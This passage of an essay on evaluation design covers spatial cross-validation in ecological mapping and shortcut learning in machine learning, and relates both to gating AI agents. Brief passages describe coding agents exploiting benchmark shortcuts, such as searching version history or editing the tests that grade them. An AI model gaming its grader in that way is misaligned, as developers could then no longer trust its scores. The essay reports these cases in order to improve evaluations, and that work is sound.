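| Leave-one-out, nearest training pixel about 50 km away | about 0.15 | – |
| Leave-one-out, nearest training pixel over 100 km away | near 0 | – |

The model explained more than half of the variation in biomass on the random split, but on the blocked split it was only slightly better than predicting the average for every pixel. Even the blocked score of 0.14 is probably too high. Biomass in these forests was autocorrelated up to about 120 km, and the clusters were at most 150 km across, so many test pixels near cluster borders still had training pixels well within that range. When a wide enough buffer separated the training and test pixels, the model explained none of the variation.

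A buffer can also lower the score by making the test unfairly hard. Removing all the data around a site may remove every example of its climate, so the model has to make predictions for conditions it has never encountered. Ploton and colleagues guarded against this by discarding test pixels whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. This check can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, as Roberts and colleagues point out, but it makes unfamiliar climates an unlikely explanation for a drop to zero.

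The model's inputs did not include coordinates, but a random forest can identify locations from other variables. One of its decision trees might select pixels where annual rainfall is below 1,600 mm, the land lies above 500 m, and the dry season lasts more than four months. Perhaps only a few districts meet all three conditions. The tree then predicts the average biomass of the training pixels in those districts. This prediction will be roughly right for a held-out pixel in one of those districts, whether or not rainfall, elevation or dry-season length has anything to do with biomass.

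Ploton and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they trained a second random forest only on each pixel's map coordinates. It did about as well as the full model, and as the buffer grew, its accuracy fell at about the same rate as the full model's. Then they predicted the coordinates from the 36 variables to within about 25 km, which is easily precise enough to exploit a pattern that extends over 120 km.

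That the two models' scores match is weak evidence on its own, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. But both models also became less accurate with distance, which is much harder to explain unless the full model was also using location. If the satellite and climate data had contained independent information about biomass, the full model should have kept some of its accuracy where the coordinates had become useless.

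### Why the residuals looked clean

A careful modeller would have checked the residuals for areas where the model's predictions were consistently too high or too low. Ploton and colleagues did this for the random split and found no spatial pattern. The random forest model had learned the regional pattern of biomass from variables that stood in for location. Each held-out pixel had neighbours in the training data, so its prediction followed that pattern too, leaving only unstructured local variation in the residuals.

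Researchers who rely on residuals can also make a block or buffer too small. Roberts and colleagues modelled where Douglas fir grows in western North America, and the residuals showed almost no autocorrelation beyond about 220 km. Yet the model's accuracy kept falling as they moved the training and test data much farther apart than that. They recommend measuring autocorrelation in the raw data first, and treating the range in the residuals only as a minimum.

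### How far the finding extends

Ploton and colleagues argued that the published carbon maps may be no better than smooth interpolation between the measured sites. They did not conclude that the maps were wrong, and they allowed that other satellite variables might be more useful. The problem also appeared outside forests, in a global map of nematodes (small worms). The nematode model had a reported $R^2$ of 0.86, using 73 predictors and a random split. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.8 on the same data with coordinates alone.

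*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a later study in which the $R^2$ of global nematode maps fell from 0.46 under random cross-validation to 0.19 under spatial cross-validation. For maps of leaf area relative to leaf weight, it fell from 0.62 to 0.30. These models kept some of their accuracy, so the central African result is an extreme case.

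Newer models that learn from satellite images in more elaborate ways can still pick up location. Many use embeddings, lists of numbers with which a neural network summarises an image. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the locations of 284 European solar farms from their embeddings. They chose solar farms because these look much alike everywhere, and none of the three sets of embeddings had coordinates as an explicit input. The average error was 180–257 km with one standard regression method, compared with about 1,350 km for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak comparison because 81% of the farms were in Spain. A fairer one is the error of 380–390 km they obtained from the raw satellite measurements.

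A model can contain such information and still have learned something real. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues, 2026) applies Ploton and colleagues' tests to maps of old-growth forest in the Romanian Carpathians. It scores each model on a scale where 0.21 means no skill and 1 is perfect. A model with only coordinates lost all skill once the buffer reached about 9 km. At 10 km, adding satellite data to terrain and road data still raised the score by between 0.21 and 0.25, so the satellite data helped identify old forest in places the model had not seen.

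The buffer did change the comparison between rival models, and a gate has to get that comparison right. With blocked folds but no buffer, the model using TESSERA embeddings led the model using conventional satellite measurements by 0.08. With a 10 km buffer, the lead was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.11. That interval includes both zero and the original lead, so some of the advantage may have come from location, but the test cannot show how much.

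Ratsakatika and colleagues also checked whether the scores fell simply because a buffer leaves less training data. When they deleted half of the training sites at random instead of by distance, scores fell by less than 0.04. With the buffer, the best model's score had fallen by 0.11, from 0.84 to 0.73.

### Location as a shared shortcut

Ploton and colleagues' model closely fits the previous section's account of unearned credit. The $R^2$ from the random split is the proxy score, while the map-makers want a model that can predict biomass where nobody has measured it. Location is the shortcut, and the random-split test shares it because the held-out pixels lie next to training pixels. Almost all of the 0.53 score was unearned credit. If the aim had been to fill small gaps between the measured plots, using location would have been a reasonable method rather than a shortcut.

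The random split also failed for the same reason. Linnenbrink and colleagues explain that random folds cannot detect this kind of overfitting because the test data still contain the spatial structures the model fitted. The buffer exposed the shortcut by making location less useful for the test pixels than it had been in training. Linnenbrink and colleagues also discuss the criticism that blocked splits are too pessimistic.

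Matters would have been worse if a team had added the 36 variables one at a time and kept each one that raised the score on a random holdout. Any variable that helped identify a pixel's location could have passed this test, even if it had no connection with biomass. A similar problem occurred with the simulated species, where random cross-validation kept choosing formulas that were too complex.

The gap between a model's scores on random and blocked splits roughly measures how much the model relies on nearby data. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) uses this measure for models that predict non-return rates in different tracts. One model's typical error was 3.9 percentage points with random folds and 5.0 with spatial blocks. These models use neighbouring tracts by design, so a gap does not by itself indicate a fault. The size of the gap also depends on what the model predicts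 and how densely researchers have sampled it. In *CityRep* (2026), a benchmark for models of cities, random splits inflated scores most for densely sampled quantities such as population.

### Where the analogy fails

Location helps a forest model only near its training data, so testing the model far from those data removes the advantage. Many of the shortcuts open to AI agents can work just as well on tasks unlike those in training. For example, an agent may still succeed by searching the version history for a fix.

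Both kinds of shortcut appear in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026). The researchers trained models to tell from satellite images whether an area contained any damaged buildings. On two datasets, the models' accuracies were 0.807 and 0.818 with a random split, where guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers held out a whole disaster at a time, the accuracies fell to 0.638 and 0.568.

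Shibli and colleagues then trained models without images. One received only background facts such as the type of disaster and the satellite sensor. It scored 0.725 and 0.600 on the random split but fell to chance on new disasters, much as the coordinates-only model did in central Africa. Another received only the number of buildings in the area and still scored 0.629 and 0.653 on new disasters. On the second dataset, it outperformed the model that used the images.

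The number of buildings remained useful because the dataset labels an area as damaged if any building in it is damaged. In every disaster, an area with more buildings therefore has more chances to be labelled damaged. Shibli and colleagues note that this may be legitimate information and not a harmful shortcut. But it is a problem for someone who wants a model that recognises damage, because a model can use the number of buildings to score better without doing so, even when whole disasters are held out.

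A random forest also absorbs dependence only by fitting the patterns in its training data, and it cannot look for new ones once testing begins. An agent can look for new patterns during testing, as the coding agents in *Coding or Cheating?* did. If developers hold out a block where one exploit does not work, an agent may find another that does. A low score on that block would still be informative, but a high score would be less reassuring than it would be for a random forest.

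Ecologists can measure on a map how far a test site is from the training data, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two coding tasks. Tasks from different repositories may share a testing tool with the same bug, so developers have to guess which tasks share a shortcut before they can separate the test set from the training data.

The most serious difference is that an agent may be able to alter its grader, for example by editing the tests that decide whether its code is correct. It can then get a passing score in any block, however far that block lies from the training data. Field crews had measured the forest tree by tree before Ploton and colleagues trained their model, and the model could not change those measurements.

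## How different the held-out data should be from the training data

Ploton and colleagues' forest model scored 0.53 on a random split, 0.14 on a blocked split and almost zero with a wide buffer. A modeller can get nearly any score in that range by changing the buffer, and so needs a reason to trust one score over the others. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argued that the blocked and buffered scores are misleading. In their view, these tests have no theoretical basis and exaggerate a map's error because they check the model only far from its training data, where it tends to do worst.

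They also saw a dilemma in the method, with no proper solution. Wider separation makes the test data more independent of the training data, but it also forces the model to extrapolate to unfamiliar conditions more often.

### The Amazon experiment

Measuring how much a test exaggerates requires knowing the true error, so Wadoux and colleagues treated a published map of forest biomass as the truth. The map covered a 928 km by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin. They trained a random forest on 500 of its roughly 1.5 million cells, using 28 variables for climate, terrain, soil and reflected light, and calculated the true error by comparing the predictions with the map in every cell. They then used each testing method to estimate that error. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training cells. The buffer had a radius of 350 km, slightly more than the range of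 autocorrelation, as in Ploton and colleagues' method.

| Training cells | Random folds | Spatial blocks | 350 km buffer | Separate random sample of 500 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | nearly unbiased | too pessimistic | far too pessimistic | unbiased |
| Drawn at random | nearly unbiased | too pessimistic | far too pessimistic | unbiased |
| Clustered | too optimistic | too pessimistic | far too pessimistic | unbiased |

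A rough calculation explains most of the table. With 500 cells placed at random over this area, an average point on the map is about 28 km from the nearest training cell. The buffered test measured the model's error at more than 12 times that distance, and it also deleted up to a quarter of the training data. Random folds have the opposite fault when the training cells are clustered, because every held-out cell is then close to training cells while most of the map is not.

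### A random sample of the map

The last column of the table is the method that Wadoux and colleagues recommend. A surveyor draws $n$ new sites from the whole area by chance, measures the true value $z_i$ at each, and compares it with the map's prediction $\hat{z}_i$:

$$\widehat{\text{RMSE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{z}_i - z_i)^2}.$$

Statisticians call this a probability sample. Every place on the map must have some chance of selection, and the surveyor must know that chance for the places drawn. (The formula is for the simplest case, where all the chances are equal.)

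The sample doesn't need a buffer around the training sites. If a tenth of the map lies within 5 km of a training site, about a tenth of the sample will too, so the places that are easy to predict count for as much as they should. Biomass is still autocorrelated, but the estimate only requires the sites to be chosen independently of each other, and the surveyor chose them that way.

Defenders of spatial splits accept all this, but point out that such samples rarely exist. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, found that none of the global maps they discussed used one. They doubted that anyone would collect one for something like soil or nematodes, since a person has to visit each site. Existing data come mostly from Europe and North America and cluster around heavily studied places. In Wadoux and colleagues' own experiment, random folds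 gave too favourable a result on clustered data. Their objection is therefore a much stronger argument against a 350 km buffer than for a random split.

### Matching the distances

In their 2026 paper, Linnenbrink and colleagues respond by dropping independence as the goal and arguing that held-out points should lie about as far from the training data as the places where people will use the model. A random split achieves this if the training sites already cover the map evenly. If the model has to predict for a distant region, only large blocks put the held-out points far enough away. The extrapolation these blocks cause is then no longer a fault, because the model will also have to extrapolate in use.

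Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues had already published a procedure for building such folds, called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching (kNNDM), in *kNNDM CV* (2024).

1. Spread points over the whole area to be mapped and measure the distance from each to its nearest training site. These distances describe the conditions of use.
2. Test whether the training sites are clustered, meaning significantly closer to one another than the points on the map are to them. If they are not, assign the folds at random and stop.
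3. Otherwise, group the sites by location into clusters, and try up to 100 different numbers of clusters. A few clusters give large blocks, while many small ones give something close to a random split.
4. Combine the clusters into the desired number of folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds.
5. For each arrangement, measure the distance from every site to the nearest site in another fold. Keep the arrangement whose distances best match those from step 1.

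The match in the last step is a Wasserstein distance. Let $G_{\text{use}}(r)$ be the share of points on the map that have a training site within distance $r$, and let $G_{\text{test}}(r)$ be the same share for held-out sites. Then

$$W = \int \left| G_{\text{test}}(r) - G_{\text{use}}(r) \right| dr.$$

Suppose four points on a map lie 10, 20, 30 and 40 km from the nearest training site, and four held-out sites lie 5, 10, 10 and 15 km away. Pairing them in order gives gaps of 5, 10, 20 and 25 km, and $W$ is their average, 15 km. Linnenbrink and colleagues also use $W$ to measure how much extrapolation a map requires, by comparing the distances from step 1 with the distances between neighbouring training sites. The result is small for an evenly sampled area and largest for a region with no training sites.

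In the 2024 tests, on an invented variable mapped across Spain and Portugal, kNNDM estimated the error reasonably well for all five sampling patterns. Estimates were better when the match was closer, and $W$ accounted for 66% of the variation in how wrong they were. In a second test, on biomass across Europe, $W$ accounted for only 28%, and kNNDM underestimated the error when the sites were strongly clustered. Geographic distance is evidently only part of what makes a prediction hard.

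Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, put the general point in a form that doesn't depend on maps. Let $T$ be a prediction task, described by its conditions and its difficulty, and let $L(T,f)$ be the error of model $f$ on it. Then

$$R_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P_{\text{use}}}[L(T,f)], \qquad R_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P_{\text{test}}}[L(T,f)].$$

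The test is biased to the extent that the task distributions $P_{\text{use}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ differ in ways that affect the error. Brenning and Suesse correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of held-out task that are common in use and rare in the test.

Their case study shows that even a random split can be too pessimistic. Germany had 503 stations measuring nitrogen dioxide, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, so the stations over-represented the places where it is hardest to predict. Weighting the stations to resemble the whole country lowered the estimated error by 15–35% compared with most other methods, including kNNDM. The weighted estimate was less precise, because so few stations represented the countryside that the 503 gave only about as much information as 63 equally weighted ones. Nobody knows the true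 error for Germany, so the evidence that the weighting works comes from their simulations, where it was nearly unbiased under all three sampling designs.

### Where no split was hard enough

For the 2026 paper, Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with four arrangements of the training data, 100 times each. The training cells were scattered at random, missing from some areas, clustered, or all in a different region from the one to be mapped. kNNDM gave reliable estimates in the first three scenarios. In the fourth, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, even kNNDM and spatial blocks, which came much closer than random folds to the right distances. The new region had conditions that the training data lacked, and dividing the same data into different folds cannot add them.

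Their answer is to limit the claim. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, had proposed marking out an area of applicability, the part of a map where a model's cross-validation error should hold on average. For each place $k$ they rescale the model's input variables to a common spread, multiply each by its importance in the model, and find the distance $d_k$ to the most similar training point. Dividing by the average distance $\bar{d}$ between training points gives a dissimilarity index:

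$$DI_k = d_k / \bar{d}.$$

An index value of 0 means that the training data contain an exact match. A value above 1 means that the place differs more from its closest training point than two training points typically differ from each other. Calculating the index between training points in different folds shows how much dissimilarity the test covered, and these values determine the cut-off. Meyer and Pebesma first set the cut-off at the 95th percentile. The published version of the method uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for checking spatial models.

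In 972 simulated mapping problems, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, and it was considerably higher outside the area. Restricting the map to this area also brought the estimates closer to the truth in the fourth Amazon scenario. Blocks tend to produce a worse score than random folds, but one that holds for a larger area, because random folds test the model only on places much like its training data.

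The index uses only the variables in the model, so it can detect unfamiliar inputs but not a shortcut that stops working on familiar ones. For example, a second archipelago with the same climate as the one in Roberts and colleagues' lizard example would fall inside the area of applicability, although the model could fail there completely.

### Forecasting performance and detecting a shortcut

Separating two aims resolves much of the dispute. A developer may want to forecast how well a model will do where people will use it, or to find out whether the model relies on a shortcut. Mahoney and colleagues draw a similar line when they call evaluating a model "subtly but importantly distinct" from evaluating a map. Wadoux and colleagues had reasonably complained that nobody had defined what validating a model, as opposed to a map, would mean. But we can define a model's reliance on a shortcut as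 how much its performance falls when the shortcut stops working and everything else stays the same.

Both camps of spatial modellers accept that the right split depends on the purpose of the test. Roberts and colleagues accept that a random split may give a fair estimate if the model will only ever predict within the places, periods or groups it trained on. They require blocks when the aim is to predict for new ones or to identify causes. Linnenbrink and colleagues want the split to match the conditions of use, but they make an exception for models built for explanation, which they expect to need tests that force extrapolation. Although the 350 km buffer was a bad way to estimate the error of the Amazon map, a buffer of similar width could still be a good way to test whether a model has learned anything about biomass beyond its location.

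A harsh split is also more acceptable for a gate because a gate is only used to choose the better of two candidates, whereas the Amazon experiment measured how far each estimate was from the true error of one kind of model. If a split is equally harsh on both candidates, the comparison between them is unaffected. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models of plant species richness in South America, one using 11 input variables and the other using only 5 of them.

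| Model | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, kNNDM folds | $R^2$, random folds | $R^2$, kNNDM folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 variables | 24.16 | 33.34 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 5 variables | 24.31 | 31.97 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The two models are nearly tied on random folds, so a gate using those folds would give no reason to choose the smaller one. The smaller model is ahead on kNNDM folds, but its lead is probably somewhat inflated because Meyer and colleagues chose the five variables by their error on kNNDM folds.

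The unfairness of a harsh split doesn't always cancel out between models, though. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) points to research in which simpler models tend to do better beyond the observed area, so a harsh split will favour them. If users only want to fill gaps between dense plots, they may end up rejecting the model that would have served them best. A wider separation isn't always better, either. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, predicted where a small gentian grows in Norway and Sweden, and checked their cross-validation scores against records from earlier years. Blocks of 422 km, the estimated range of autocorrelation, did better than blocks of 200 km or 600 km.

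The two aims differ more for AI agents than for maps. A biomass map that is right because of location is still right at that location, since Wadoux and colleagues score it against the biomass itself. An agent that passes a task through a shortcut may not have done the task. The invented candidate from earlier actually solves 55% of tasks but scores 68.5%. If future tasks contain the shortcut as often as the present ones, 68.5% is an accurate forecast of its future score. A held-out repository without the shortcut gives 55%, which is 13.5 points too low as a forecast of that score but is the correct share of tasks the candidate solves.

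### Can developers sample an agent's future tasks?

Wadoux and colleagues' standard is still useful because it prompts a developer to consider what population the holdout represents. A random split of a benchmark gives a good sample of that benchmark, but real work may look quite different. When a user reports a new bug, usually nobody has fixed it yet, so searching the version history, as some agents did on SWE-bench Verified, would turn up nothing useful. A holdout drawn from real, current requests would have exposed this shortcut even if nobody had suspected it. It would not expose a shortcut that works just as well in real use, such as writing answers that please a lenient grader that the company also uses after release.

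Sampling is feasible when an agent has one job and a steady stream of requests. KARMA's population, for example, is the advertising decisions that Alibaba's merchants will face in the coming months, and recent logs are a reasonable stand-in. *REAP* (2026) similarly turns real sessions between developers and a coding assistant into test tasks. It keeps the original prompts and the actual mix of programming languages and types of work, and replaces tasks over time so that they stay recent. The result is still not a probability sample of everything the assistant does, because it excludes conversations with more than one request and work that a program can't check.

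Those omissions matter because real tasks are often vague. *AlphaEval* (2026) collects 94 tasks from companies that use agents in their core business, and notes that such tasks carry constraints that outsiders cannot see. The best agent averaged 64.41, well below agents' scores on research benchmarks. But the companies all agreed to take part, so it is unclear how well their tasks represent agents' work in general.

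Many developers skip the holdout and measure how the agent performs in actual use. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign each request to a version of the agent. An A/B test comes close to the random sample that Wadoux and colleagues want, because every request can have a known chance of going to the new version. But it also exposes users to that version before anyone has accepted it. Shadow deployment, which *REAP* describes, avoids this by running the new version on live requests without showing users its answers. Someone still has to judge those answers, so the grader's weaknesses remain.

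Even a good sample goes out of date. Linnenbrink and colleagues warned in 2024 that a kNNDM estimate holds only while the area of use stays the same, and that the method cannot be used if nobody knows the area in advance. The problem is probably worse for agents, because people give an agent harder work once it has done well on easier work. A random sample can also miss rare situations. If one request in 10,000 lets an agent do serious damage, a random sample of 2,000 requests has about an 82% chance of containing no such request.

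Nobody can list the future tasks of a general-purpose model, let alone sample them at random, so no split between training and held-out data will reliably predict how the model performs across all its uses. But detecting a particular shortcut requires only two sets of tasks that are alike except that the shortcut works in one and fails in the other. Neither set has to resemble the tasks that users will bring.

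## What shortcut-learning studies found when the test data changed

Many machine-learning studies have tested a model on ordinary held-out data and then on data where a suspected shortcut no longer works. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reviews this research and uses a toy example to explain shortcut learning.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger than the moons. A network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or position. All three rules also work on new pictures made the same way, so an ordinary test does not show which one the network has learned. This network had learned position, and it did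 no better than guessing when the researchers removed the link between position and shape.

The test has to change the feature that the network's rule depends on. A network that counted white pixels would fail on pictures with random sizes, but one that relied on position would still pass.

Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible decision rules into four nested classes, each a subset of the one before:

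1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails because every picture has white pixels.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training data. Some of them overfit, so they fail on new pictures from the same source.
3. Rules that also work on new data from the same source. Shortcuts belong here.
4. The intended rule, which keeps working when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

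Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, express the difference between a shortcut and the intended rule as two conditions. Let $L_{\text{in}}$ be a model's average error on data from the training source and $L_{\text{out}}$ its average error on the changed data. If $\theta^*$ is the intended solution, then a shortcut solution $\theta_s$ satisfies

$$L_{\text{in}}(\theta_s) \approx L_{\text{in}}(\theta^*), \qquad L_{\text{out}}(\theta_s) \gg L_{\text{out}}(\theta^*).$$

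A random split measures only $L_{\text{in}}$. Both definitions also assume that the shortcut fails on the changed data. Neither would cover an exploit that worked on every available test, although that would be the worst case for a gate.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. One reason is that most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

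Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher risk score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The shortcut was to predict pneumonia from the patient's hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the joint test. A network can easily learn such a rule because the images reveal the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the token wasn't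 necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

The ordinary holdout did not reveal this, even though Zech and colleagues had used a blocked split, putting all the images of each Mount Sinai or NIH patient in either the training set or the holdout. Both sets contained images from both hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped as much on the holdout as in training.

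Despite the drop to 0.815, the network probably read X-rays from Indiana about as well as those from the places where it had trained. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Knowing the hospital helps to rank patients only when the test compares patients from different hospitals, and those comparisons had raised the joint score to 0.931. Anyone who suspected the shortcut could have found it without new data, by scoring the network on each hospital separately.

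Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems changed. They trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out patients from the same group and on the Indiana images.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
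|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks' ranking by Indiana score is the exact reverse of their ranking by ordinary score, but the Indiana order is uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The gap between the two columns is better established. It was statistically significant for all four unbalanced groups and close to zero for the balanced one.

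Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington found a more extreme case in models for detecting COVID-19. As the university's Allen School (2021) explains, developers had taken all their positive X-rays from one dataset and all their negative ones from another, so a model could get every answer right by recognising the dataset. The team trained models the same way. These models did well on held-out images from the combined data, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. They had relied on cues such as text markers and the patient's position.

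No split of the combined data could have exposed this, because any holdout with both positive and negative images would have had the same perfect link between disease and source. Scoring each source separately would have worked for Zech and colleagues' network, but it was impossible here because each source had only positive or only negative patients. The team also trained models on the second dataset, whose images came from a single region and seemed less likely to contain such a link. Those models did much worse on outside data too.

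Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one possible shortcut. If such a model can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. These tests found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes could still contain shortcuts that nobody tested for.

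Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that shortcuts like this, which come from common medical practice, may work well at other hospitals. The model could still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube. Even a test that covers many hospitals needs untreated patients to expose this shortcut.

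### Sentences that share their words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines a language task, deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that ignores word order can't tell these cases apart. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models used a shortcut, answering "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first.

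The models had trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs from crowd workers. In 2,419 of these pairs, all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The answer was "follows" in 2,158 of them and something else in only 261. A holdout of 10,000 similar pairs would contain about seven such exceptions, so a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. In about half of the exceptions, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, and a model can get those right with another crude rule, based on negation.

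McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set, HANS, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. In every pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first, but it follows from the first only half the time, so the shortcut fails on the other half. BERT, then one of the best language models, was right on 98% of the pairs where the second sentence followed and 12% of those where it didn't. Its overall score of about 55% looks like guessing, but the separate scores show that it was consistently applying the shortcut.

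McCoy and colleagues also tested people, because unusual sentences might simply be harder. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with the 92% an earlier study reported for MNLI, so HANS is harder. But they did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided results.

They then tried to remove the shortcut by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. The table gives the results for four models. "Misleading pairs" are the HANS pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The results for these pairs are averaged over three types of overlap.

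| Model | MNLI test, original training | MNLI test, with added pairs | Misleading pairs, original training | Misleading pairs, with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% | 12% | 100% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% | 1% | 100% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% | 6% | 97% |
| DA | 72.4% | 66.0% | 2% | 67% |

A gate that required a one-point gain on the ordinary test would have rejected all four retrained models. On that test, two improved by 0.3 points and two got worse, although all four did far better on the misleading pairs.

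The last column overstates the repair, because the added pairs came from the same templates as the test. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of training, the models did well on some of the omitted ones and failed completely on others. They also tested BERT on a separate set of comparisons with overlapping words. The extra training raised its score on the misleading cases from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

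HANS has been public since 2019, so a current model may have trained on its sentences or similar ones. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues expect tests of this kind to need regular replacement, and they cite a test of common-sense reasoning that turned out to contain more shortcuts than its designers expected.

### Models that tie on the holdout

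The two versions of BERT differ by 0.3 points on the ordinary test and by 88 points on the misleading pairs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Such models may behave very differently on other data, and their held-out scores give no reason to prefer one over another.

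McCoy and colleagues had changed the training data. D'Amour and colleagues found that much smaller changes can affect how models perform on stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't measure. They retrained models with the same data and design, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. The ordinary scores hardly changed, but the stress-test results differed. This happened in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

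If the new conditions were just harder, or if the training data forced every model to use the same shortcut, we would expect all the scores to fall by similar amounts. But the scores of identically trained models diverged, so at least some of these models must have learned different rules from the same data.

In the pneumonia study, the hospital predicts disease in the training data, so a model that uses it gets a better ordinary score and is more likely to pass the gate. D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on surgeons' ink markings around suspicious lesions. When the procedure is underspecified, by contrast, the intended rule may score just as well as the shortcut, in which case chance decides which model the gate keeps.

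This difference affects whether removing the shortcut lowers ordinary accuracy. If two models tie on the ordinary holdout, developers can use a stress test to choose between them without losing accuracy there. If the shortcut adds real predictive power, a model without it will score lower on that holdout, and developers who require a gain there will reject it.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. A stratified test scores the model separately for each group, such as each hospital. A shifted test uses data that differ in a specified way, such as images from a new hospital. A contrastive test changes one feature of an input, such as the text marker on an X-ray, and checks whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

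### Choosing a model with validation data

Research on domain generalisation aims to train models that work on data sources, or domains, they have never seen. Researchers train on several domains and test on another. Before testing, they must choose among many versions of a model trained with different settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that this choice is difficult when the test domain differs from the training domains. They argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to make this choice.

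Testing models on held-out data from the training domains favours any shortcut those domains share. ColoredMNIST, for example, is a set of handwritten digits with added colours. In two of its domains, the colour indicates the right label 90% and 80% of the time. In a third, the relationship is reversed, and the colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time. On validation data drawn equally from the first two domains, a model that uses only colour would score 85%, while a model that uses shape and is right 75% of the time in every domain would score 75%. In the reversed domain, the colour model would score only 10%.

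Holding out a whole domain would not help if developers had only the first two, because the colour model would score 80% or 90% on either one.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results that fit this explanation. The shortcut was colour, and standard methods did well where its correlation with the label had the usual direction but badly where it was reversed. Adding a domain with the reversed correlation nearly closed the gap between the worst domain and the typical one, while adding another with the usual correlation left the gap large.

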